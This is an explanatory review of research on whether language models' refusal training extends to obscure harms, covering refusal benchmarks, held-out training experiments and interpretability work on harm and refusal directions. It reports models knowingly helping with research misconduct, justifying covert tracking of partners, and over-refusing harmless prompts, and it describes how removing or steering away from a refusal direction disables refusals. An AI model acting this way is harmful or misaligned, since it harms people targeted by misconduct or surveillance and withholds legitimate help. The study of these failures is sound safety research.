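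Claude 3 Sonnet refused 70% of requests for automated decisions on average, but the rate varied widely by topic. It refused over 90% of requests about insurance eligibility and social scoring, but under 20% of those about housing and employment. Wrongly denying someone a home is at least as serious as wrongly denying them insurance, so a sensible policy seems unlikely to produce this difference.

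### Evidence from 2026

Newer models show a similar pattern. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 and Grok 4.20. Overall, the models did not comply in 77% of cases. The rate was 95% for violent crimes and 92% for sex-related crimes, but only 47% for specialised advice.

Li, Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to analyse how models phrase their refusals, and their 14 categories average only about 14 prompts each. All 16 models answered the same prompts, so the responses are not independent. With 14 prompts about specialised advice and a correlation of 0.5 between models' results on the same prompt, the 224 responses would give about as much information as 26 independent ones. The margin of error on the 47% would be about ±19 points. The gap between advice and violent crimes is far too large to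 be chance, but the 3-point difference between violent and sex-related crimes could easily be chance.

Li, Wang and colleagues also removed any prompt that Llama Guard 3 did not label unsafe, so harms too obscure for that model to detect would not appear in any category.

The largest comparison is *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), which ran 121 models through 46 tests in nine areas. It measured the gap between a model's best and worst categories within each test, then averaged the gaps for each area. The paper concludes that safety training works like overfitting, in that models learn to handle the harms in their training data but fail to generalise beyond them. The table shows four of the nine areas.

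| Area | What the categories are | Average gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak robustness | Kinds of trick | 47.0 points |
| Over-refusal | Kinds of harmless prompt | 41.1 points |
| Safety alignment | Kinds of harm | 16.8 points |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Changes of style or spelling | 13.6 points |

These figures give little support to the claim about overfitting to particular harms. The gap for safety alignment, which compares kinds of harm, is the second smallest of the nine, and part of it must come from picking the best and worst of several noisy rates. The 47-point gap shows that a model that resists one trick may fail against another, which is a different weakness. To demonstrate overfitting, Deniz and colleagues would also have needed to know which harms were in each model's training data.

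The large gap in over-refusal fits their interpretation better. Models refuse some kinds of harmless prompts far more often than others, as they would if they were reacting to alarming words.

But the small gap for safety alignment is not strong evidence that refusals extend to obscure harms. Fourteen of the 20 top-ranked models score above 90 out of 100 in this area, which leaves little room for differences, and the tests reuse public datasets that may contain few obscure harms. A model's scores can also vary across categories. On one test, Grok 3 scored above 90 in two categories and below 70 in three others, though Grok 4 partly closed these gaps.

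AI companies publish some results by category when they release a model. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the gain, so a weak category can improve by more than 30 points between models when a developer works on it. Anthropic added an election integrity test for Claude Opus 5, which gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8. But developers build a separate test for a harm only after deciding it matters, so these tests are unlikely to reveal a weakness nobody has thought of.

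Anthropic also has a separate test for tracking and surveillance, and outside evidence suggests this is sensible. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) examined requests to justify abusive behaviour in different kinds of relationship. Claude Sonnet 4.5 justified the behaviour without any ethical caveat in 11 responses, all of which concerned using technology to track or monitor someone. None concerned harassment, coercion or intimate-image abuse. Monitoring may look milder than these behaviours because people also do it for legitimate reasons, such as keeping track of a young child.

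### Research misconduct as a low-profile harm

Faking data in a drug trial can hurt many patients, but few people would think of it first if asked how AI could be dangerous. This makes research misconduct a good test of whether refusals extend to less prominent harms.

For *SciIntBench*, Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026) wrote 270 scenarios in ten categories, including fabrication, plagiarism, authorship and peer review. Each scenario has one harmless version and four that ask about or request misconduct, some more openly than others. They gave all 1,350 prompts to 16 models released between 2024 and 2026.

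| Version | Who wrote it | Typical request | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most overt | People | Asks whether an openly improper act is acceptable | 79.4% |
| Overt | Claude Fable 5, from the most overt version | Asks the model to carry out the act | 55.5% |
| Covert | People | Asks how to pursue the same goal, described less openly | 45.4% |
| Most covert | Claude Fable 5, from the covert version | Asks for a finished piece of work that serves the goal | 28.3% |

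The refusal rate fell from 79.4% to 28.3% when the misconduct was hidden, but the kind of request also changed. If a user asks whether it is acceptable to invent missing results, a simple no counts as a refusal. Comparing the overt and most covert versions is fairer, because both ask the model to do something and Fable 5 wrote both. The drop between those versions is 27 points, not 51. The figure for covert requests is the least certain of the four, since the main judge agreed with human labels on only 77.7% of them.

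A follow-up by Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, confirmed that the kind of request affects how often models refuse. The study used Fable 5.1 to rewrite 32 instructions as questions about whether the same act would be acceptable, and the refusal rate across eight models rose from 52% to 88%. In SciIntBench, models refused 90.5% of the most overt requests from naive users but only 76.2% of those from users who intended to deceive people. This may be because naive users are probably more likely to ask for permission.

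Models refused more often when the misconduct involved peer review or human and animal subjects than when it involved fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, which make up the official US definition of research misconduct and are surely the best-known kinds. Refusal therefore doesn't simply increase with how well known a kind of misconduct is. The field of research made little difference. Refusal rates in machine learning, biomedicine and social science were never more than 7.2 points apart for any version, so models were probably not reacting to the vocabulary of one field.

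SciIntBench has no well-known harm for comparison, so its low refusal rates could come from the wording of the prompts, the mildness of some of the misconduct, or the misconduct's obscurity. A researcher could separate these explanations by writing the same prompt versions for a better-known deception of equal severity, such as falsifying a company's accounts.

### Recognising misconduct and helping anyway

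Models might help with misconduct because they don't recognise it. To test this, Meguimtsop and Acuna asked the eight models, in separate conversations, whether fulfilling each request would involve misconduct. They then compared the answers with the models' responses to the requests themselves.

| Version | Identified as misconduct | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Most overt | 98% | 85% |
| Most covert | 91% | 33% |
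| All four misconduct versions | 92% | 58% |

The models complied with 66% of the most covert requests that they had identified as misconduct. Across all four versions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied with 5.9% of the requests it had identified, while GPT-4o complied with 72.5%.

These recognition rates may be slightly too high, because the models also labelled about a quarter of the harmless requests as misconduct. If a model that fails to recognise a problem still labels the request as misconduct a quarter of the time, the true recognition rate for the most covert requests is (0.91 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 88%. Since the models refused only 33% of these requests, they must have recognised the problem and still helped in at least 55% of cases. Ignorance of research norms therefore cannot be the main reason they helped.

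However, Meguimtsop and Acuna acknowledge that their test doesn't show what a model recognises while writing its answer. They also tried a system prompt that told the models to state, before responding, whether a request would facilitate misconduct. Refusals of the most covert requests rose from 33% to 76%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 2% to 6%. This suggests that many models have the relevant knowledge but don't use it unless told to. The prompt helped some models less than others. Llama 4 Maverick refused only 31.1% of the most covert requests, up from 5.6%.

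### Low refusal as policy

The main objection to comparing categories is that a low refusal rate may be what the developer wants. Categories differ in severity and in how often people need help for good reasons. A developer that wants its model to refuse violent crimes but answer most medical questions will produce a gap like 95% versus 47%, even if the model's refusals extend perfectly to obscure harms. The same may be true of pharmacology in SoSBench.

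Zeng and colleagues give one apparent example of a company's policy affecting what its models refuse. OpenAI removed military uses from its list of prohibitions in January 2024, and two newer versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused fewer than 10% of requests in that category. But one of those versions came out in November 2023, before the published change. The average refusal rate across all the categories in OpenAI's policy also fell, from above 60% in older versions to below 40% in the newest, so the drop for military requests may have been part of a general decline.

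Differences between models on the same prompts are better evidence that developers' choices matter. On the biology prompts in RefusalBench, refusal rates ranged from 0.6% to over 90%. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), a paper about editing refusals into models, includes results for two unmodified Google models on health prompts from SORRY-Bench. Gemma 3 4B refused 10% of them and Gemma 2 9B refused 90%. The rates appear to come from only ten prompts, but the gap is too large to be chance. If health advice were too far from the usual safety examples for refusals to extend to it, both models should have had low rates.

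To tell policy from failure, a researcher needs more than the category's overall rate. Suppose that half of the requests for advice are mild and half are dangerous. A model that refuses 10% of the mild requests and 84% of the dangerous ones has an overall rate of 47%, and so does a model that refuses 47% of each. Only the 10% and 84% would fit a sensible policy. Several kinds of evidence can help in this way:

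| Evidence | If the developer permits the answers | If refusals failed to extend |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | It allows the requests that the model answers | It forbids them |
| Severity within the category | Refusals rise steeply with severity | Refusals change little with severity |
| Content of the answers | They leave out what would do serious damage | They include it |

A company's written policy may allow medical or legal advice only if a professional checks it. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a test of the model alone cannot account for such checks.

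Adding an explicit rule to the system prompt does not establish why models refuse less often without it. When Meguimtsop and Acuna listed ten principles of research conduct and told the models not to help anyone violate them, refusals of misconduct requests rose from 58% to 86%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 2% to 4%. Most of the models could therefore apply the rule, but they might have needed the reminder either because their developers had permitted such help or because their refusal training had not extended to research misconduct.

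On the present evidence, policy probably explains much of the low refusal rate for specialised advice. Research misconduct is a better candidate for a real failure, since probably no developer has decided to permit faked trial data, though a lenient policy might allow some of the milder requests. Policy certainly doesn't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's 59% on cyber jailbreaks, because OpenAI describes the requests as disallowed. But those requests used tricks, so the result is weak evidence about obscure harms.

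Even a real failure in one category need not come from a shortage of training examples. Tran and colleagues could check this because the models they tested were trained on a publicly available safety dataset. It had about as many examples on adult content as on other subjects, and their quality did not seem especially low. The model was also not unusually bad at adult content before safety training, when it gave safe responses to 29.9% of the adult prompts and 22.8% of the privacy prompts. The safety-trained version, beaver-7b-v3.0, gave safe responses to 62.3% and 100%, respectively.

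The training data may still have been part of the cause. Tran and colleagues trained their own models with and without 577 examples in which the preferred response looked clearly less safe than the rejected one. Removing these examples made responses about adult content safer. But nobody could have predicted which category would be weak by counting the examples in each one.

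## Training on some harms and testing on others

Only an experiment that controls the training data can show whether missing examples cause weak refusals. If a commercial model refuses to help forge dam inspection records, it may have generalized from examples of refusing to help with bombs, or its developer may have included a request to forge inspection records in the training data.

Even a developer that knows its own data learns little about the effect of one training choice by comparing two finished products. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 Thinking differed in safety training, but also in architecture, other training data and general ability. Yuan and colleagues therefore trained another pair of models that were meant to differ only in safety training. An experiment on obscure harms likewise needs models that differ only in which harms their training data covers.

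### The held-out design

The researcher starts with a model that answers nearly every harmful request and makes several copies. One copy gets narrow refusal training on a single kind of harm, such as harassment. Another gets broad training, with the same number of examples spread over many kinds. The researcher then tests every copy, and the starting model, on a kind of harm that the narrow training left out. If the narrow copy refuses more of these requests than the starting model, its refusals have transferred. The broad copy's refusal rate shows roughly how much improvement was possible.

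The training can be ordinary. For *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), an early example of the approach, Bianchi and colleagues paired unsafe requests with refusals. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) later added refusals from their dataset to three collections of everyday instructions. The held-out design differs by deliberately omitting a harm from the training data. It is hard to keep that harm fully held out, because a model can learn to refuse it in other ways.

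A held-out harm can enter the training data through requests that fit two categories. A threat to publish someone's medical records, for example, is both harassment and a violation of privacy. In the safety dataset *Aegis2.0* (2025), annotators could give the same example several harm labels. A researcher who sorts such data by main label and leaves out "privacy" may still train the model on privacy violations whose main label is "harassment". The researcher can avoid this by checking every training example for the held-out harm, whatever its main label.

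A more serious leak comes from the starting model, which may already have safety training. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) gave the same preference training to two versions of each of three open models. One was the original release, which already had safety training, and the other had its refusals removed. After the new training, the harmful compliance rate on SORRY-Bench was 6.7% for the original Llama 3 8B and 28.9% for the version without refusals. On AdvBench the rates were 0.0% and 15.6%. A researcher who used only the original version could easily credit the new training with refusals Meta had taught the model earlier.

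A result in *C-ΔΘ* has the same problem. Editing Llama 3.1 8B to refuse requests about crime raised its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, which covers many categories of harm, from 75.0% to 95.2%. The model already had safety training, so the edit may only have strengthened existing refusals rather than extended refusal from crime to other categories.

A *helpful-only* model, one without refusal training, is a better starting point. OpenAI's researchers made one from GPT-4o by removing safety-related requests and refusals from its post-training data and then rewarding the model for answering every query (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). But even pretraining data can contain refusals. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) turned harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines to help. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that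 models with no safety training already have much of the internal signal that later drives refusals.

Experiments on models with this prior knowledge are still valid, since the models people use have it too, but they measure how far refusal training extends with the help of what the model had already learned. Complete control would require building the training data from scratch. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) does this with an artificial world of medical questions, in which the researchers decide exactly what the model is trained on and which requests count as harmful. A similar world could make some harms rare by design, although the results might not carry over to models trained on real text.

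Finally, refusals can spread too far. In *Dialectics of Alignment*, Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained components of a model to give a fixed refusal message in four categories of harm. The resulting model refused nearly everything, even after further training on 800 informative answers. A test on held-out harms therefore needs to include harmless requests too.

### Training on harassment, testing on weapons

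The most careful held-out experiment so far is in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, by Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026). They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023, to follow everyday instructions but not to refuse. This helpful-only model gave harmful answers to 92.1% of their HarmBench requests.

They then trained twelve models from it, each on 500 helpful examples and 500 safety examples. They wrote the safety examples using *constitutional AI*, in which a model criticises and revises answers according to a list of written principles, called a constitution. The helpful-only model answered a harmful request, and a much larger model, Hermes 3 405B, revised the answer over several rounds. Del Pinal and colleagues chose Hermes because it had little safety training, and more extensive safety training might have shaped the answers more than the constitution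 did.

The researchers wrote four constitutions. The model is meant to judge actions by their results under the consequentialist constitution, by duties and prohibitions under the deontological one, and by good character and judgement under the virtue one. Under the "subordinate" constitution, it is meant to serve humans and accept their authority. For a sample request about ruining a colleague's reputation, all four led to a response that discouraged the plan, but for different reasons.

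For each constitution, Del Pinal and colleagues trained one model on broad safety data, one on only harassment examples and one on only examples of illegal acts. They held out chemical and biological weapons from the harassment training and misinformation from the training on illegal acts. To check for these held-out topics, they had Claude and Gemini review 700 candidate prompts for each narrow set. They removed two harassment prompts with chemical or biological content and found no prompts about illegal acts that involved misinformation.

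The table shows harmful compliance rates on the two held-out categories. Claude Sonnet 4 judged five answers per prompt, and each rate is the average of those judgments.

| Constitution | Weapons, after harassment training | Weapons, after broad training | Misinformation, after training on illegal acts | Misinformation, after broad training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 97.6% | 97.6% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
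| Virtue | 44.3% | 8.6% | 13.3% | 4.1% |
| Subordinate | 44.3% | 10.5% | 28.9% | 24.1% |
| Consequentialist | 31.9% | 13.8% | 24.4% | 5.2% |
| Deontological | 36.7% | 7.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

Training on harassment examples, with none about weapons, lowered harmful compliance on weapons to an average of 39.3%. Broad training lowered it to 10.1%, so training on harassment achieved about two thirds of the improvement from broad training. For misinformation, training on illegal acts achieved 86% of that improvement. These fractions are probably a little too high, because only some of the broad examples concerned the category being tested, and a model trained on, say, 500 examples about weapons might have done better.

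Across all 240 HarmBench requests, harmful compliance ranged from 4.4% to 15.8% after broad training, 9.5% to 19.4% after training on illegal acts, and 18.5% to 35.8% after training on harassment. Even the worst narrow model, the subordinate one trained on harassment, had a rate 56 percentage points below the starting model's.

The models trained on illegal acts answered only 9.0% of the weapons requests harmfully on average, slightly fewer than the broadly trained models. This result is less reliable than the previous one because Del Pinal and colleagues had checked the illegal-acts prompts only for misinformation. Some of those prompts may well have involved drugs or weapons, so the models could simply have learned from similar examples.

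### What the models may have learned

Lexical overfitting does not easily explain these results. Requests for insults and requests for chemical weapons share few words that signal harm, so a model that had learned only such words from the harassment prompts should have improved little on weapons requests.

Del Pinal and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining and that later training selects one of them. A few hundred refusals about harassment could then bring out a character that also objects to weapons. To test this, they asked the models about 360 ethical statements. On the 100 statements about deontology, the deontological model trained on harassment answered as a deontologist would 96% of the time, compared with 63% for the starting model and 32% for its consequentialist counterpart.

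This is weaker evidence than it seems. The refusals in the safety examples included reasons, often in the language of the relevant theory, so the models may partly have been repeating phrases from their training. The reasons may also have helped the refusals transfer. If so, a developer that trains on one-line apologies should expect less transfer than this. Del Pinal and colleagues didn't test training on refusals without reasons.

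They also did not measure over-refusal. The models still discussed ethics, so they were not refusing everything, but they may have become too cautious about chemistry. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) controlled for over-refusal in *Before Retrieval Begins*. They tested whether training a model to refuse in writing also stops it from fetching web pages for harmful purposes, and they counted a fall in harmful fetches as transfer only if the model still fetched pages for harmless purposes.

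The comparisons between constitutions need more caution than the overall finding. Del Pinal and colleagues' significance tests treat five answers to the same prompt as five independent results. The paper uses only 42 weapons prompts and 54 misinformation prompts, and reports one trained model for each condition. The 9-point difference between the consequentialist and deontological models on misinformation could therefore be chance, although a fall from 97.6% to 39.3% is too large for that.

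### The copyright requests

Del Pinal and colleagues left out HarmBench's copyright requests, which make up a quarter of its text-only prompts. Their broadly trained models did badly on these requests, as did larger models with full safety training. If narrow training had no effect on how models handle copyright requests, including them at their usual share would reduce the 56-point improvement to about 42 points, so the overall finding would still hold.

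But the omission matters for obscure harms, because it may hide a failure to transfer. Del Pinal and colleagues think the likely cause is that their training prompts contained few good examples about copyright. If so, copyright was accidentally a held-out category, and refusals learned on many other kinds of harm did not extend to it.

They also suggest that the constitutions may have had trouble with copyright. This is plausible, since reproducing a song's lyrics does much less harm than complying with the other requests, and a principle against hurting people may not cover it. The result is a reminder that transfer can fail, but because copyright is familiar to nearly everyone, it is little evidence of whether obscurity makes transfer fail.

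### Why this doesn't settle the question

The experiment shows that a small model's refusals can extend to kinds of harm that are absent from its refusal training. It doesn't show that they extend to obscure harms, because the held-out categories, chemical weapons and misinformation, are among the best-known dangers. Holding out a category makes it rare in the safety data but doesn't make the model less familiar with it. Mistral 7B had probably read many condemnations of chemical weapons before its refusal training, but it is unlikely to have read nearly as much about an obscure harm such as forging dam inspections.

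Transfer measured in a 7-billion-parameter model may also differ from transfer in a model hundreds of times larger. Kumar and colleagues gave three sizes of Qwen3 the same standard safety training, starting from versions with their refusals removed. Average harmful compliance on three benchmarks was then below 10% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model but about 33% for the 8-billion-parameter one. However, they ran each size only once, and the smallest model may have seemed safer because it was less able to give a useful answer.

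### Two experiments with less prominent harms

Hashemzadeh and colleagues included some less prominent harms in their experiment. They trained components of Mistral 7B on harmful answers in four categories: cybercrime, drugs and weapons, economic crime, and psychological harm. They then used 800 safe answers from the same categories to teach the model how to combine the components. The share of safe responses rose from 16% to 83% in those four categories and from 18% to 87% in fifteen others. Among those fifteen, it rose from 23.1% to 94.0% for environmental damage and from 26.1% to 92.0% for animal abuse.

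The safe behaviour appeared to transfer completely. But the training aimed for informative answers that left out anything dangerous, rather than refusals, and it may generalise differently from refusal training. Some of the fifteen categories are also close to the four in training. White-collar crime, for example, is hard to distinguish from economic crime. Environmental damage gets less attention than cybercrime, but it is not obscure.

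Kumar and colleagues found evidence to the contrary. They knew exactly what was in their training data, about 7,400 pairs of safe and unsafe responses, and used GPT-4o-mini to sort the training and test prompts into the same set of categories. The table shows some of the results after standard preference training, pooled across three models whose earlier refusal behavior had been removed.

| Kind of harm | Share of training prompts | Harmful compliance rate |
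|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4% | 7.1% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Physical harm | 12.2% | 8.3% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 36.2% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 24.2% |
| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 43.5% |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Harmful compliance was 29.7% in categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts and 16.5% in the other categories. The gap was about the same without political campaigning, professional advice and prompts that were not clearly harmful (26.7% versus 13.8%), so different standards for mild requests don't explain it.

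Child sexual abuse is an exception. It was the rarest category in training, yet the models gave no harmful answers to requests about it. The models may have needed very few examples because it is one of the most widely condemned harms, or some of their original refusals may have survived the attempt to remove them. Fraud is also very well known and had more training examples, but it had one of the highest rates of harmful answers, so public familiarity is not enough to ensure refusals either.

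Kumar and colleagues did not set these frequencies deliberately, so their results can't show that the scarcity of examples is the cause.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have trained a model on well-known harms and then tested it on obscure harms of equal severity. It would need four copies of the same helpful-only model, each with the same number of training examples:

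- **Well-known:** 500 requests about well-known harms, paired with refusals.
- **Obscure:** 500 requests about obscure harms, paired with refusals.
- **Mixed:** 250 of each.
- **Control:** 500 harmless requests, paired with helpful answers.

Every copy would also get the same 500 helpful examples, so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything. The researcher would then test all four on new requests about both kinds of harm, and on harmless requests from the same subjects. Here are some invented results:

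| Training set | Well-known harms refused | Obscure harms refused | Harmless requests on obscure subjects refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 8% | 5% | 1% |
| Well-known | 94% | 62% | 20% |
| Obscure | 81% | 86% | 4% |
| Mixed | 92% | 83% | 5% |

*Transfer* is the gain on obscure harms from training on well-known ones, divided by the gain from training on obscure ones:

transfer = (62 − 5) / (86 − 5) = 57 / 81 = 0.70

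A value of 1 means that examples of well-known harms work as well as examples of obscure ones, and 0 means that they don't help at all. In this example, training on well-known harms achieves 70% of the possible gain, but the model still fails to refuse 38% of the obscure requests, compared with 14% after training directly on obscure harms. The mixed set does almost as well as the obscure one with half as many obscure examples, so a developer in this position should add some obscure harms to its data but would not need to replace the well-known ones.

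Transfer in the opposite direction is (81 − 8) / (94 − 8) = 0.85. Transfer is lower after training on well-known harms, which suggests that they are worse examples to learn from. Equally low transfer in both directions would probably have meant that any two different sets of harms transfer imperfectly.

Some of the 57-point gain may come from excessive caution, because the model trained on well-known harms also refuses 20% of harmless requests on obscure subjects. Subtracting each model's refusal rate on harmless requests from its rate on harmful ones gives scores of 4 for the control, 42 for the model trained on well-known harms and 82 for the model trained on obscure harms. Transfer then falls to (42 − 4) / (82 − 4) = 0.49. Reporting transfer with and without this correction would show how much of it depends on refusing too much.

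The researcher needs to match the training and test requests in the same way as in a test of specialist hazards, and should make the refusals equally long and detailed in every set. SciHazard and the SoSBench prompts by Jiang and colleagues could supply some of the material, though SoSBench's filter makes a new set preferable. The researcher should also check that the starting model understands the obscure requests.

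It is harder to decide how closely the obscure training examples should resemble the obscure test requests. If both sets cover forged safety records, the 86% measures the effect of direct training on that harm. If the training set covers forged records but the test covers rare toxins, the 86% depends on transfer between two obscure harms, and dividing by it makes training on well-known examples look more effective. Using the same topics in both sets, without near-duplicate prompts, fits the definition of transfer more closely.

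With 400 independent test requests about obscure harms, the 95% margin of error on the 0.70 would be about ±0.07. With 50 it would be about ±0.19, which is too wide to tell good transfer from mediocre. These margins leave out random variation in training, which can be large. When Kumar and colleagues repeated their standard training of Qwen3 8B three times, the harmful compliance rate on AdvBench averaged 45.9%, with a standard deviation of 10.3 points. The missing experiment would therefore need several runs for each training set. That is feasible at this scale, since Del Pinal and colleagues estimate that training all their models would take only a few hours on one high-end graphics processor.

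## Looking inside the model for a general representation of harm

A held-out experiment can show that refusals extend to a kind of harm missing from the training data, but not why. One explanation is that the model has a general internal signal for harmful requests, and refusal training taught it to refuse when that signal is active. The model would then refuse an obscure request too if it activated the same signal. Researchers can look for such a signal in open models, whose internal calculations anyone can inspect.

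### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called an *activation*. In Llama-3.1-8B the list has 4,096 numbers, so each activation is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. If the activations for harmful and harmless prompts tend to lie in different parts of that space, a *direction* leads from one group to the other.

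The usual way to find it is the difference of means. A researcher runs both kinds of prompt through the model, records the activations at the same layer and token position, and subtracts one average from the other:

direction = mean(activations for harmful prompts) − mean(activations for harmless prompts)

If each prompt were represented by two numbers instead of 4,096, the harmful average might be (6, 3) and the harmless one (2, 3). The direction would be the difference between them, (4, 0). A new prompt at (5, 9) would lie three quarters of the way from harmless to harmful along that direction, and its second number would make no difference. Researchers compare two directions using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

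A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads activations. It learns a weight for each number and computes

score = w · x + b

where x is the activation, w the list of weights and b a constant. A score above zero counts as harmful. A common measure of a probe's quality is the AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

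### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Much of this research starts from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues examined 13 open chat models. In each one, they found a single direction in the activations that helps cause refusals. Removing it largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, such as a request to list the benefits of yoga.

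But the models refused nearly all the harmful prompts and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so the difference between the two groups could reflect harm, refusal or both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harm from refusal by studying the exceptions, namely harmful prompts that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's request, the answered harmful prompts lay closer to other harmful prompts. A few formatting tokens later, just before the model replies, they lay closer to other answered prompts. The refused harmless prompts lay closer to other harmless prompts at the first position and to other refused prompts at the second. The model seems to represent harm first and refusal slightly later.

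Zhao and colleagues also asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm, and had them answer only "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction left it at "No". A reader of their summary on the forum LessWrong objected that the refusal direction may not have caused a real refusal in this test, because a model that answers "No" hasn't declined to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work shallowly, by directly prompting words of refusal. The objection doesn't affect the more important result, which is the one for the harmfulness direction.

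The two signals are more separate in some layers than in others. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found both signals in five model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, the signals' directions were most similar around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular in the late layers.

A model can therefore fail to refuse an obscure harmful request either because it does not represent the request as harmful or because it represents the harm but does not go on to refuse. The second failure occurred with the 62 harmful prompts in *SafeDepth* that registered as dangerous and still got harmful answers. It probably also occurs when models identify research misconduct and help anyway.

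*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) suggests one way this could happen. In OLMo-3-7B, refusals drew on a signal for harm and not on the broader moral content that the model also represented. The model might therefore represent a request as wrong but not refuse it if there is no obvious victim. However, the causal evidence comes from only 42 pairs of requests in one model, and refusals in Llama-3.1-8B seemed to draw on the broader moral content.

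### How much of the harm signal is general

If a model represented each kind of harm with its own unrelated signal, training it to refuse well-known harms would give it nothing to apply to obscure ones. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary between categories of harm, while refusal directions are more consistent. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of the variation in harmfulness directions in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*.

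For each of 11 categories, they wrote 100 pairs of prompts with a similar topic and form, such as copying a colleague's private files and backing up one's own. The difference of means gave a direction for each category, and a further set of pairs from all the categories gave a shared one. They then removed the shared part from each category's direction:

remainder = c − (c · g) g

Here c is the category's direction and g is the shared direction, scaled to length 1. If c is (3, 4) and g is (1, 0), the remainder is (0, 4), which has no component along g.

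Park and colleagues added each remainder to the activations for harmless prompts and asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm. The remainders for hate, harassment and violence and for adult content made a yes answer much more likely in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects, and those for the other five categories, including fraud and malware, had little or none. The order of the categories was much the same across the models, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.97.

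They differed more in what made them refuse, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.80. The remainder for adult content caused the most refusals in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B but ranked only fifth in Llama 3 8B. In Qwen, the remainder for hate raised judgements of harm by 60.6 percentage points yet caused refusals of only 1.0% of the prompts. The one for illegal activity raised judgements by just 5.1 points and caused refusals of 7.1%. (Qwen needed a stronger push than the other two models, so the sizes of the effects are not comparable between models.)

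Since the remainders for fraud and malware had so little effect, the shared direction probably accounts for most of what marks those requests as harmful. A model could use it to recognize an obscure harm too, but is unlikely to have an extra signal for that harm, as it does for hate. This might help explain why Kumar and colleagues' models answered requests about fraud and malware more often than hateful ones. Adult content doesn't fit this explanation, though, because it was the weak category for Tran and colleagues despite its strong signal here. Park and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one, so their shared direction describes harms that these models already refuse.

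*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing obscure hazards. It compares a refusal direction built from general harms with Llama-3.1-8B's activations for specialist questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Harmless prompts had a cosine similarity of about 0.03 with the direction, and a reference set of harmful prompts about 0.34. The specialist questions that the model refused more than half the time reached only 0.11–0.12. The signal was present but weak, possibly because the subjects are obscure. However, many of the questions ask for facts rather than help with an attack, so a weaker signal may be appropriate.

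### A shared mechanism for harmful answers

Another way to look for a general representation of harm is to study how models produce harmful answers. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) searched for the weights (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that contribute most to harmful answers but little to ordinary ones. They found that these made up about 0.0005–0.001% of all the weights. Setting them to zero made answers much less harmful, even when the researchers prevented the models from refusing. The models kept most of their other abilities, but they followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests.

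Orgad and colleagues used only one kind of harm, such as malware, to find weights that also mattered for other kinds, such as hate speech and physical harm. They excluded prompts that fitted both the category used to find the weights and the one used for testing, so overlapping examples don't explain this. Models with these weights altered could still recognise harmful requests and explain the dangers, so the shared mechanism produces harmful answers but doesn't detect harmful requests.

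The result supports the idea that models treat different harms as related, but it may not hold for obscure ones. The separation between harmful and ordinary answers appeared mainly in models with safety training, and Orgad and colleagues suggest that it is tied to the topics a model has learned to refuse. All five of their test categories were well-known harms. If a model treats a question about an obscure toxin as ordinary chemistry, it may answer with the weights it uses for ordinary chemistry. Researchers could test this by removing the weights identified from well-known harms and measuring whether answers about matched obscure harms also become less harmful.

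### Models that reason before answering

The single-direction account of refusal also needs revising for models that write out their reasoning. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. Pushing its activations away from refusal while keeping its original reasoning made it answer 39% of them. When the model wrote new reasoning under the same push, it answered 94%. Given that new reasoning without the push, it answered 48%.

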